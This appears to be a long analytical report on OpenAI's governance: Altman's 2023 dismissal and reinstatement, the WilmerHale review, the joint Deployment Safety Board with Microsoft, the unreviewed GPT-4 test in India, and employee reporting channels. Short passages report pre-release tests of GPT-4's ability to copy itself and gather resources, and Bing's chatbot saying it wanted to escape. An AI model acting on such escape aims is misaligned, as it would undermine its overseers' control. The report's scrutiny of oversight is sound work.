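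Sutskever had checked very little of what he wrote in the memo. He wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He based this on what Murati had told him about her conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive, and did not ask Lightcap. He also relied on Murati when he wrote that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, and did not ask Brockman. He did not speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. "It didn't occur to me," he said about speaking to several such people. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to two colleagues, but he did not know whether they had.

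He told Eddy he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". He also thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. But he did not withdraw the memo's conclusion, and when Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which is a reason to read his memo as advocacy. But by the time he testified, he owned OpenAI equity that had risen in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, so he had nothing to gain by telling a court that the chief executive lied. At the trial in May 2026, he confirmed what he had written and called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal",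 according to 97.9 WEVE.

Murati's testimony is more valuable because it covers episodes she witnessed herself. Khaleej Times reported that she said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also wanted him to stay as chief executive, and pressed the directors in 2023 for a fuller justification of the dismissal. That makes it hard to discount her testimony as hostility toward him. It also means that, although she believed Altman had lied to her about a safety review, she did not think this was enough to remove him.

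### Disputes over who should be a director

In 2023 the board was also trying to recruit new members. According to Heath, the candidates included the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. A director with that background could have read test results directly and judged whether an approval meant much. Toner agreed under oath that Altman had dragged his feet, and said he had "contributed to us significantly being deadlocked". Altman generally proposed people with experience of commercial start-ups. Such directors were useful to a fast-growing company, so his preference isn't evidence of bad faith. But the outside directors went without technical help, and Christiano didn't join the board until September 2026.

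Toner testified that in April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo should probably leave because of a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, which offers chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner was surprised, because the directors had agreed that a conflict was excessive only if a director was closely involved with a company training its own competing models, and Quora bought access to other companies' models. When she said so, Brockman gave a different reason, which was that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was causing confusion inside OpenAI. Altman then agreed to talk to D'Angelo about it. Toner later found that Altman either had not done so or had complained only that Poe offered models from Anthropic, a competitor. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse, because D'Angelo had become more active in overseeing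 the company.

That conclusion is her interpretation. The emails themselves would be better evidence, and her account of them could be checked against the originals.

Toner's own seat came into question that autumn after she published a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Altman misled another director about McCauley's view on whether Toner should leave. McCauley confirmed in her deposition that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave. Her testimony is stronger evidence of what she had said than of what Altman told the other director.

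Neither dispute was about a model's safety. But directors who oversee safety rely on comparing what each has heard, and that becomes difficult if the chief executive misrepresents their opinions to one another.

### What the 2023 reporting promises would have changed

The table applies the promises that OpenAI made to the board in December 2023, about reports, documents and audits, to the earlier episodes.

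| Episode | Evidence | Likely effect of the promises |
|---|---|---|
| The outside directors had no notice of ChatGPT's launch | Sworn by three former directors; disputed by Altman | Regular news of the model's risks, but no guaranteed notice of a launch |
| Altman did not disclose that he owned the Startup Fund | Ownership documented; non-disclosure sworn; financial stake disputed | None, as the framework does not deal with conflicts of interest |
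| Altman said the DSB had approved three GPT-4 enhancements | His statement sworn to be a factor in the dismissal; its falsity reported | A clearer right to demand the records, but no automatic copy of a DSB decision |
| A GPT-4 test in India went ahead without DSB review | Sworn | Little, unless someone brought the test to the SAG |
| Altman told Murati that GPT-4 Turbo did not need DSB review | Sworn by Murati; challenged by OpenAI's lawyer | The directors might have noticed a missing review, if staff reported it |
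| Altman misrepresented directors' views or dealings to one another | Sworn by Toner and McCauley | None |

The promises would have helped most with the three GPT-4 enhancements. In 2022 the directors had a spoken assurance from Altman. With a written case or a monthly report, they could have compared his words with a document that other people had prepared, and might have found a discrepancy within weeks. Altman would also have had a reason to check the facts before he spoke. Written documents like these protect against honest mistakes as well as lies, and they don't require the directors to accuse anyone.

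But the directors would have received documents about the SAG's process, while the claims at issue in 2022 and 2023 were about the DSB, which the framework's governance rules left out. To check those claims, the directors would still have had to know there was something to ask for. The India test would have been even harder to check, because the problem was that a review did not happen, so there were no review documents to request.

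The promises also did little to address fear of the chief executive. Murati and Sutskever were two of the most senior people at OpenAI. Murati had the screenshots and Sutskever sat on the board, yet he sent the evidence in a disappearing email and kept it from Altman. He also believed that Altman had retaliated against Murati for her feedback. The staff writing a monthly safety report would be more junior, and the chief executive would receive it at the same time as the board. They could report a worrying test result without much risk, since that was their job. Writing that the chief executive had misdescribed a review would be far harder, and no reporting rule called for it.

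Outside auditors could have helped, because they would have had less to fear from Altman. But an auditor could have confirmed every score on the Scorecard and still missed a false statement made in a meeting.

By December 2023 the board had also lost its informal source of information inside the company. The three outside directors had received the memo because Sutskever sat on the board with them and could approach them as a colleague. None of the new board's three members worked at the company, so they were freer of Altman's influence than a board with three insiders, but they depended more on the written reports because none of them saw the company's work every day.

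## The firing and return of Sam Altman, and what it showed about the board's power

The directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and by the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back. No higher authority had overruled them, and their legal powers had not changed, but the consequences of standing by the dismissal had become far more serious.

### From the dismissal to the deal

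On paper the board was very powerful. It could dismiss the chief executive, remove directors and choose their successors, and it controlled the for-profit business. Dismissing Altman required four of the board's six votes, which came from Sutskever and the three outside directors. Investors had no vote, and the board acted without consulting the largest one, according to Fortune (2023).

In its announcement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it and said it had lost confidence in him. It made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman lost his board seat and the chairmanship, but OpenAI said he would keep his job and report to the new chief executive. He quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Madry also resigned.

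Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she wanted him to stay and moved to rehire him once she was in charge. The two also exchanged texts, which jurors saw in 2026. Fortune reported that Altman asked her whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad". Within two days of the dismissal, the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch.

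That weekend the directors also considered a proposal for Anthropic, a competitor, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Sutskever did not know which company had approached the other first. The directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. A merger would have given the board a ready-made management team, which it badly needed and had not arranged before it dismissed Altman.

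On Monday 20 November, almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. The board had needed his vote to remove Altman, but with Altman and Brockman gone it had only four members, and Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were a majority without Sutskever. They could have refused to resign for as long as they liked, but on Tuesday they agreed to bring Altman back.

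### Why it became so hard to hold out

Signatures on the employees' letter rose quickly on the Monday. The journalist Kara Swisher posted a count of 505 out of 700 employees, and by the afternoon there were more than 700 signatures, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97 percent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to its story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Even if several dozen were false, an overwhelming majority of employees would still have signed.

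InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported that employees told the directors they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and threatened to go to Microsoft unless the board resigned. After a walkout, the board would still have controlled OpenAI's models and code, but it would have had almost nobody to run or improve them. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, especially when nearly every colleague has signed, so the number of signatures probably overstates how many employees would have left. But the directors could not find out the real number without risking a walkout.

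Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman, according to his trial testimony as reported by RTÉ, but he misjudged how employees would react. He said in his deposition that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

The employees also wrote in the letter that when executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed, they were told this would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever confirmed the exchange under oath and attributed the remark to Toner. The remark is defensible as a statement about a charity, since the directors owed their duty to the mission and the company was only a means to it. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but his answer that weekend was "definitely" no. Toner's remark must have sounded to employees as if a director did not care whether their workplace survived.

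**Microsoft's offer.** Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, was willing to hire Altman and the employees who followed him. In a message that OpenAI published, Altman later thanked Microsoft's executives for being "ready to welcome all of us" if the effort to save OpenAI failed. People who threaten to resign usually risk losing their income and their colleagues. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk, because the staff could have left together and continued to work for Altman.

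The researchers' possible move to Microsoft also undermined the best argument for letting OpenAI collapse. A director who thought the company dangerous might have accepted its destruction if that had stopped the work, but the move would have let the work continue at a company that the charity's board did not control. Refusing to reinstate Altman could therefore have left the board with less influence over advanced AI than giving in.

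When the board fired Altman, employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors in a sale that had not yet closed. The investors were paying for the company's future profits, so they could be expected to offer less or withdraw if its chief executive and researchers left. The dismissal therefore threatened many employees with a personal loss when they were close to being paid.

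It is impossible to know how many employees signed for financial reasons, because those who admired Altman and those who wanted to sell shares both had reason to want him back. Sutskever, who held equity, testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal he was not concerned about losing it. This is some evidence that money was not the only motive, but he had helped start the crisis and was not a typical employee.

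Investors were trying to restore Altman, and Microsoft signalled that it would not oppose his return, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Although investors could not vote the directors out, they could decline to invest again. OpenAI needed their money for computing power, so a board that lost their confidence would have struggled to pursue the mission in the way the company had chosen.

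During the crisis, the directors did not publish an example of what Altman had done. Their announcement contained one general accusation, and Murati pressed them for a fuller justification but did not get one. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors who had not explained their accusation and whom most employees had probably never met.

The directors may have had good reasons to say so little. Lawyers often advise silence, and much of the board's evidence consisted of Murati's screenshots, which would have been hard to publish without exposing her. Some of the evidence was also second-hand, and Altman could have challenged it in public. But the board had more control over its own silence than over the other pressures it faced. Although it could not have stopped Microsoft from making an offer, it could have prepared an explanation that protected its sources,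 and told senior staff before telling the public.

### The settlement

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, although the employees had demanded that every director resign. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat. The new board was to oversee an independent review of what had happened.

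The directors who had dismissed Altman won some concessions. One of them stayed on the board, Altman would be investigated, and he would not sit on the board that investigated him. But they failed to keep him out of the chief executive's job, which was the main purpose of the dismissal.

Altman regained his seat on 8 March 2024, less than four months after losing it. The board elected three other directors at the same time: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Brockman did not return to the board. The table shows how the membership changed and how many votes a decision would have needed if it required only a simple majority of all the directors.

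| Date | Directors | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 4 of 6 |
| 17 November 2023 | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 3 of 4 |
| 29 November 2023 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo | 2 of 3 |
| 8 March 2024 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo | 4 of 7 |

### The WilmerHale review

WilmerHale, an American law firm, conducted the review. A special committee of Taylor and Summers hired it on 8 December 2023 to examine the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. Over three months the firm read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers to the old board and other witnesses. It also considered management problems that nobody had brought to the old board. OpenAI announced the result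 on 8 March 2024, the day Altman rejoined the board.

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to his dismissal. It criticized the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. This fits poorly with the board's November announcement, which described a "deliberative review process". Sutskever also thought the process had been rushed.

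WilmerHale found that the old directors had acted within their "broad discretion" when they dismissed Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding favours Altman only to a limited extent, because conduct can justify a dismissal without making one compulsory. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

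OpenAI published only a summary, in which the special committee did not disclose whether WilmerHale thought Altman had misled the directors, or about what. WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement had "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons. This confirms that the directors dismissed Altman because they thought he lacked candour, but it leaves open whether they were right. Readers could not check the central finding against any of the 30,000 documents.

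The committee was also reporting on the company's own chief executive. Taylor and Summers had not been on the board that dismissed Altman, which made them more independent than D'Angelo would have been. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he said he was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. However, they had joined under the settlement that restored Altman, and a finding that he was unfit would have reopened the crisis they had come in to end. This is a good reason to have published more of the review, though it does not show that the review was biased.

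Dissatisfied with the summary, Toner and McCauley wrote in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable. They attributed the "breakdown in trust" to things Altman did, though the phrase could also describe two parties who had simply stopped getting on. They again blamed his conduct in court in 2026. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

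The role of safety concerns in Altman's dismissal is unclear. According to the summary, the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. Toner agreed about the pace, writing after she left the board that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Fortune, 2023). But McCauley later testified that one factor in the dismissal was Altman's claim that the joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4.

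These statements are compatible if the directors were worried about Altman's honesty and not about GPT-4 itself. The summary is therefore easy to misread. The directors had not found a dangerous product, but at least one of them thought she had been misinformed about how OpenAI checked for danger, and a board needs that information to oversee safety.

Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, took a stricter view than the special committee. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Schizer answered that a nonprofit's board cannot accept such conduct. His opinion depends on those assumptions, some of which OpenAI's lawyer had challenged. But if they were correct, it is hard to see how the special committee could have had full confidence in Altman without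 at least explaining why this episode did not matter.

### What the crisis implies for the reversal right

OpenAI published the board's right to reverse decisions on dangerous models four weeks after the directors agreed to take Altman back. The board had just failed to enforce its decision to fire him, but that does not prove the right was worthless, because firing a chief executive is a much bigger step than delaying a model.

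If the board delayed a model's release by three months, employees would still have their jobs, their shares and their chief executive, so they would have little reason to move to Microsoft. The directors would not need to find an interim chief executive over a weekend, and they could end the delay if new tests showed they had been too cautious.

The board would probably also be better prepared than it was in November 2023, when it relied on a private memo whose author had spoken to few of the people it described. Under the framework, a reversal would normally follow a written case from OpenAI's staff that Leadership had already seen and answered. That would avoid several of the mistakes WilmerHale identified. Some employees would presumably support the delay because their tests had led to it, so the board would be less likely to face nearly unanimous opposition from employees.

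One reason for pessimism is that the board depends on the chief executive to carry out its orders. If it tells him to hold back a model and he refuses, or complies slowly and incompletely, its main remaining sanction is to dismiss him. Its right to reverse decisions is therefore only as strong as its willingness to fire him. Since November 2023, everyone involved has known that Altman could leave and take most of the staff with him, so he would not need to threaten it.

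A long delay to an important model would also bring back many of the same pressures. Competitors could take customers, investors could value the company less, and employees might get less for their shares. The board might again be unable to explain its decision, because the evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon may be too dangerous to publish. Most employees, after months of building the product, would then hear only that the directors had stopped it.

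The crisis's relevance to the reversal right depends mostly on the length of the delay and the chief executive's attitude. It has very little bearing on a short delay that the Safety Advisory Group recommends and he reluctantly accepts. It is much more relevant to an indefinite hold on OpenAI's best model that he publicly opposes, because that would soon become a dispute over who runs the company. The board's power to overrule him would also matter most in that kind of case.

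The directors who would have to decide are different people, which could help or hurt. Those who joined in March 2024 had run or advised large organizations, so employees would find it harder to call them incapable. If Sutskever was right that inexperience caused the rush, they should also handle a confrontation better. But OpenAI had made a majority harder to assemble. From March 2024, opponents of a decision by Altman needed four votes instead of two, and he held one of the seven. *OpenAI The Board Expands*, a commentary on the new appointments, called him "one very solid vote for Sam Altman". OpenAI's framework does not require him to abstain when the board reviews his own decision.

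The new directors also knew what had happened to their predecessors, so they had reason to be cautious about confronting Altman even if they felt no loyalty to him. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw "little chance of another dramatic termination" and thought the new board was putting the company under more pressure to deliver returns to investors. She was writing about Altman's spending, on which directors and investors have similar interests. But if the board delayed a profitable model for safety reasons, it would be acting against those investors, and it would need Altman to believe that it might still dismiss him.

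## Microsoft's joint safety board with OpenAI and its observer seat

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, has taken part in its oversight in two ways. It helped decide whether OpenAI's strongest models were ready for release through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which the companies ran together. It also held an observer seat on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024, which let it follow the directors' discussions but not vote.

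### How the DSB reviewed a model

Microsoft (2023) described the review in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI established the Deployment Safety Board's processes in 2021, before any regulation or public pledge called for such a review. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment means using a model in a product, such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

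Staff prepared detailed papers for each review on how the companies had identified, measured and limited the model's risks, including through adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The papers sometimes included third-party evaluations. Microsoft then separately reviewed the safety of its own products, because a search engine or chatbot can have safeguards that the underlying model lacks.

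OpenAI said in its statement for the summit that the DSB dealt with deployment, not earlier decisions such as whether to train a model of a certain scale. It called GPT-4 the DSB's "first eligible deployment". Microsoft wrote that the DSB had reviewed "several frontier models, including GPT-4". The two statements can both be true if the other models came later in 2023.

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft identified the DSB's members. Microsoft's paper described the DSB's paperwork and named the co-chairs of the company's internal Responsible AI Council, president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, but not the people who made the DSB's decisions. The DSB's voting rule is also unclear, and it matters more than the names. Either company could have stopped the other's release if each had a veto, but under majority rule the company with more seats could have outvoted its partner.

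### What the DSB could block

According to OpenAI, the DSB "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". Taken literally, this gave the DSB a stronger right than the one OpenAI gave its directors two months later, because the DSB had to approve these decisions, while the directors could reverse decisions already made.

Unlike the directors, the DSB also had authority over Microsoft. OpenAI stated that it did not distribute the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its most powerful models "outside of OpenAI and our technology partner Microsoft". So if the directors had ordered OpenAI to hold back a model that Microsoft already had, Microsoft would still have been technically able to use it, though its contract might have forbidden that.

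OpenAI did not explain what would happen if either company went ahead without approval. The DSB presumably relied on both companies to ask for its approval and accept its decision.

Its thresholds were also ambiguous. A faster and cheaper version of a model that the DSB had already approved could count as a new release or as the same model. A similar question arose over GPT-4 Turbo, when Altman allegedly told Murati that the model did not need the DSB's review.

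OpenAI did not describe any reporting line from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to its directors, which helps explain why the directors relied on Altman's word about three GPT-4 features. In October 2023, the company wrote that lessons from the GPT-4 review would inform the Preparedness Framework, and that the roles of both might evolve.

### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022, Microsoft began testing a new version of Bing with users in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI did not announce until March 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, made the story public in June 2024 in a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. He said he had been told that Microsoft ran the test without approval from the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB). By his account, the DSB learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting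 strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely.

Fortune (2023) offers some support for the strange behaviour. It reported that a user in India had complained about "Sydney", Microsoft's code name for the chatbot, on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But a user cannot tell which model is producing a chatbot's answers, so the complaint does not show that GPT-4 produced them.

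Microsoft's account of its testing in India changed over time:

- **February 2023.** After Sydney alarmed users in the United States, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models".
- **June 2024.** Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the tests Kokotajlo described had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it.
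- **After the denial.** Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

The confirmation probably came before April 2026, although Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, places it after an investigation that The New Yorker published that month. The Lowdown Blog (2024) copied a later version of the New York Times article in June 2024, and in that version Shaw "initially denied" the claims. The newspaper would have had little reason to add "initially" unless Microsoft had already changed its position.

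The denial affected how people judged Kokotajlo. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, written while the denial still stood, called the Bing test his "sole specific complaint" and warned that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed. His one concrete example therefore looked weak when public attention was greatest, although he was right about the model.

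Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2023 paper, which dates the DSB's processes to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models the DSB had reviewed. Either the companies reorganized or renamed the body in between, or one of the two statements is wrong.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* agrees with McCauley's testimony that Altman did not tell the board about the test. Madhyamam, summarizing The New Yorker, adds that McCauley heard about the test informally, after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

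Whether Altman concealed the test depends on what he knew by the time of the meeting, which the summary leaves unclear. According to the summary, OpenAI advised Microsoft against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway, but OpenAI's leadership did not know about the deployment at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from staff who did not tell their superiors, in which case Altman might have had nothing to report at the meeting. If he did know, he withheld from the directors that OpenAI's most important partner had bypassed the companies' joint safety review.

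Members of the public were using the chatbot during the test, and Microsoft's description of the DSB covers downstream deployment as well as a model's first release. The test was arguably still too small to count as a deployment, and Microsoft regards gradual release as a safety measure in itself, because problems can be found while few people are using a product. A small test may deserve a quicker review, but it is hard to see why it should have none.

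GPT-4 did not turn out to be catastrophically dangerous. Before its public release, an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions and found them ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources without human help. OpenAI also hired cybersecurity experts, who found that GPT-4 was poor at building working attacks. These results suggest that the users in India faced little risk of catastrophe from the model. The review should still have taken place, because its purpose was to establish this before anyone outside the companies used the model.

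The response was at least as worrying. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored", according to Madhyamam. If Kokotajlo and Hilton are right, Microsoft broke the companies' own rule without consequences. This was an early test of whether the companies would respect that rule, since GPT-4 was the first model eligible for the DSB's review.

The directors could have discovered that the review was missing by comparing the DSB's approvals with a list of every place where either company was running an unreleased model.

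### The observer seat

Dee Templeton, a Microsoft vice-president, took the observer seat that the company received in the November 2023 settlement. A board can usually ask an observer to leave during confidential discussions.

The seat was most useful to Microsoft as a source of early warning. An observer would probably notice the directors losing confidence in the chief executive before they announced his departure. On safety, the observer could have asked questions about a model but could not have delayed it or voted to reverse a decision by Leadership. Microsoft had a much more direct role on the DSB, where it helped to approve releases.

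Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024. GamesIndustry.biz's *Microsoft relinquishes non-voting observer seat on OpenAI board* reports that Keith Dolliver, Microsoft's deputy general counsel, wrote to OpenAI that the role was "no longer necessary". He said Microsoft had seen "significant progress from the newly formed board" over the previous eight months and was confident in OpenAI's direction.

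Microsoft also had a competition-law reason to leave. The European Commission, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority and the US Federal Trade Commission had all been looking into its partnership with OpenAI. Such inquiries ask, among other things, whether an investor has gained control or influence over a company without buying it outright. A non-voting seat is weak evidence of control, but regulators could easily point to it, and Microsoft lost little by giving it up. GamesIndustry.biz described the withdrawal as distancing Microsoft from these concerns. Dolliver's explanation could also be true, since a company that trusted the new board would have had even less reason to keep a seat that attracted regulators' attention.

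OpenAI decided to have no more observers from its partners and to hold regular meetings with important partners and investors instead. It did not give the seat to another investor, and Apple, which had been expected to take a similar seat, did not get one. These meetings can keep a partner informed about the business, but they do not let it watch the directors deliberate. Zico Kolter's current observer seat on the for-profit's board serves a different purpose, because he represents the nonprofit's safety committee rather than an investor.

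### Safety terms in the companies' agreements

Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI have also given it influence over safety. The earliest reported example concerns the "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles. Under this clause, OpenAI would stop competing with another developer that came closer to building AGI safely, and would help it instead. Tech Brew reported that Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, made the clause his top safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. According to his notes, he found out as the deal closed that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger.

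The veto would have weakened the clause in the situation it was written for. A merger that helped a competitor could have cost Microsoft much of the value of its investment, so Microsoft would have had a strong reason to block it. If the veto was still in force in November 2023, it might also have been an obstacle to the merger with Anthropic that the directors briefly considered. But the evidence for the veto is Amodei's notes, reported secondhand, and Amodei now runs a competitor.

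In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement that extends Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. The rights now include models developed after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement does not define the guardrails or name anyone to judge whether they are appropriate. The companies also agreed that if OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, an independent panel of experts will verify the claim. The panel could affect how long some of Microsoft's rights last, but its task is to decide whether a system is AGI, not whether it is safe to release. Neither provision establishes a joint review before release.

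It is unclear whether the DSB still exists. In a February update, OpenAI (2025) named the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee when describing its "structured oversight and decision making." Two months later, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* listed the advisory group, Leadership and the committee in its summary of how safeguard decisions are made. Microsoft has its own procedure in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which covers deployment decisions and oversight and includes capability thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

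These documents are consistent with the DSB having closed, leaving each company to review models separately. But OpenAI also left the DSB out of its governance rules in December 2023, two months after describing it as part of its safety work, so its absence from later summaries is weak evidence that it has closed. Without a DSB or something similar, no known body has to approve both companies' deployment of an OpenAI model.

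### Whether a partner makes a good overseer

Microsoft knew far more about OpenAI's models than most outsiders could. It supplied the supercomputers on which OpenAI developed them and had access to the weights. It also had staff who could use that access, including a team it set up in 2018 to find failures in AI systems by attacking them. OpenAI's part-time directors had no technical staff of their own, so a Microsoft reviewer would have been much better able to notice a weak test.

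Microsoft also had some reason to be careful, since Bing's users would blame it if a model embarrassed or harmed them. The company put Bing Chat through many rounds of adversarial testing before its limited preview. Even so, in February 2023 the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine.

But Microsoft profited from releasing models and was in a hurry to compete in search. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot into Bing on an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. In this case, Microsoft was less cautious than the company it was supposed to help oversee. In the disputes over the three GPT-4 features and GPT-4 Turbo, by contrast, the accusations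 concern OpenAI's own chief executive. On the available evidence, neither company reliably restrained the other.

A joint board can still work when the partners' interests differ. For example, Microsoft might be reluctant to sell its corporate customers a model that OpenAI is happy to offer to the public, and that reluctance would protect other people too. The board is less likely to work when both companies want a release, because nobody on it then loses money by approving one. OpenAI reportedly disapproved of the India test, which went ahead anyway.

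A firmer veto would let Microsoft delay an OpenAI release for commercial reasons and call it a safety concern, since the companies sell competing AI products. It would also look more like control to a competition authority. Microsoft gave up its nonvoting observer seat while authorities were examining the partnership, and a formal power to stop OpenAI's products would have been much harder to defend.

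The directors also had to negotiate with Microsoft about money while relying on it as a reviewer. In 2023, Microsoft invested $10 billion and received a larger financial stake. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer, an expert witness paid by Musk's lawyers, testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in this deal and in the 2025 recapitalization without properly evaluating what it received in return. Microsoft's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion. Even if both deals were fair, OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computing power, which would have made it risky for the directors to punish Microsoft for skipping a safety review.

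## How employees can bring safety concerns to the board

Before November 2023, the outside directors often learned of problems informally, for example from Sutskever's memo. OpenAI has since set up formal channels for employees to report problems, and California law now requires some of them. Employees can report safety concerns anonymously, but company staff usually read the reports first and decide whether any director will see them.

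### The hotline and the disputes of 2024

When the board announced the outcome of the WilmerHale review in March 2024, it also promised a hotline that employees and contractors could use anonymously. The hotline, called the Integrity Line, opened the next month and takes reports at any hour, according to OpenAI (2026). Staff from Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security handle reports of possible violations, and the company may pass some of these reports to the board's Audit Committee.

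Four disputes that spring and summer gave employees reasons to hesitate before using it.

In April 2024, OpenAI fired a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Aschenbrenner also said that he wrote a memo criticizing OpenAI's security, gave it to some directors after a security incident, and received a formal warning for doing so. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. The company could have fired him for a leak and still been wrong to warn him about the memo. For the board, the alleged warning matters more than the dismissal, because employees who expect to be disciplined for writing to a director will write to their managers instead.

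In May, the press revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later made the India test public, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the clause from future contracts and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report problems at AI companies.

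Former employees can be valuable informants for a board because their jobs no longer depend on the chief executive. But the exit agreements still gave the company financial leverage over them. A private conversation with a director might not have counted as disparagement, but someone with $2 million at stake had good reason not to risk it.

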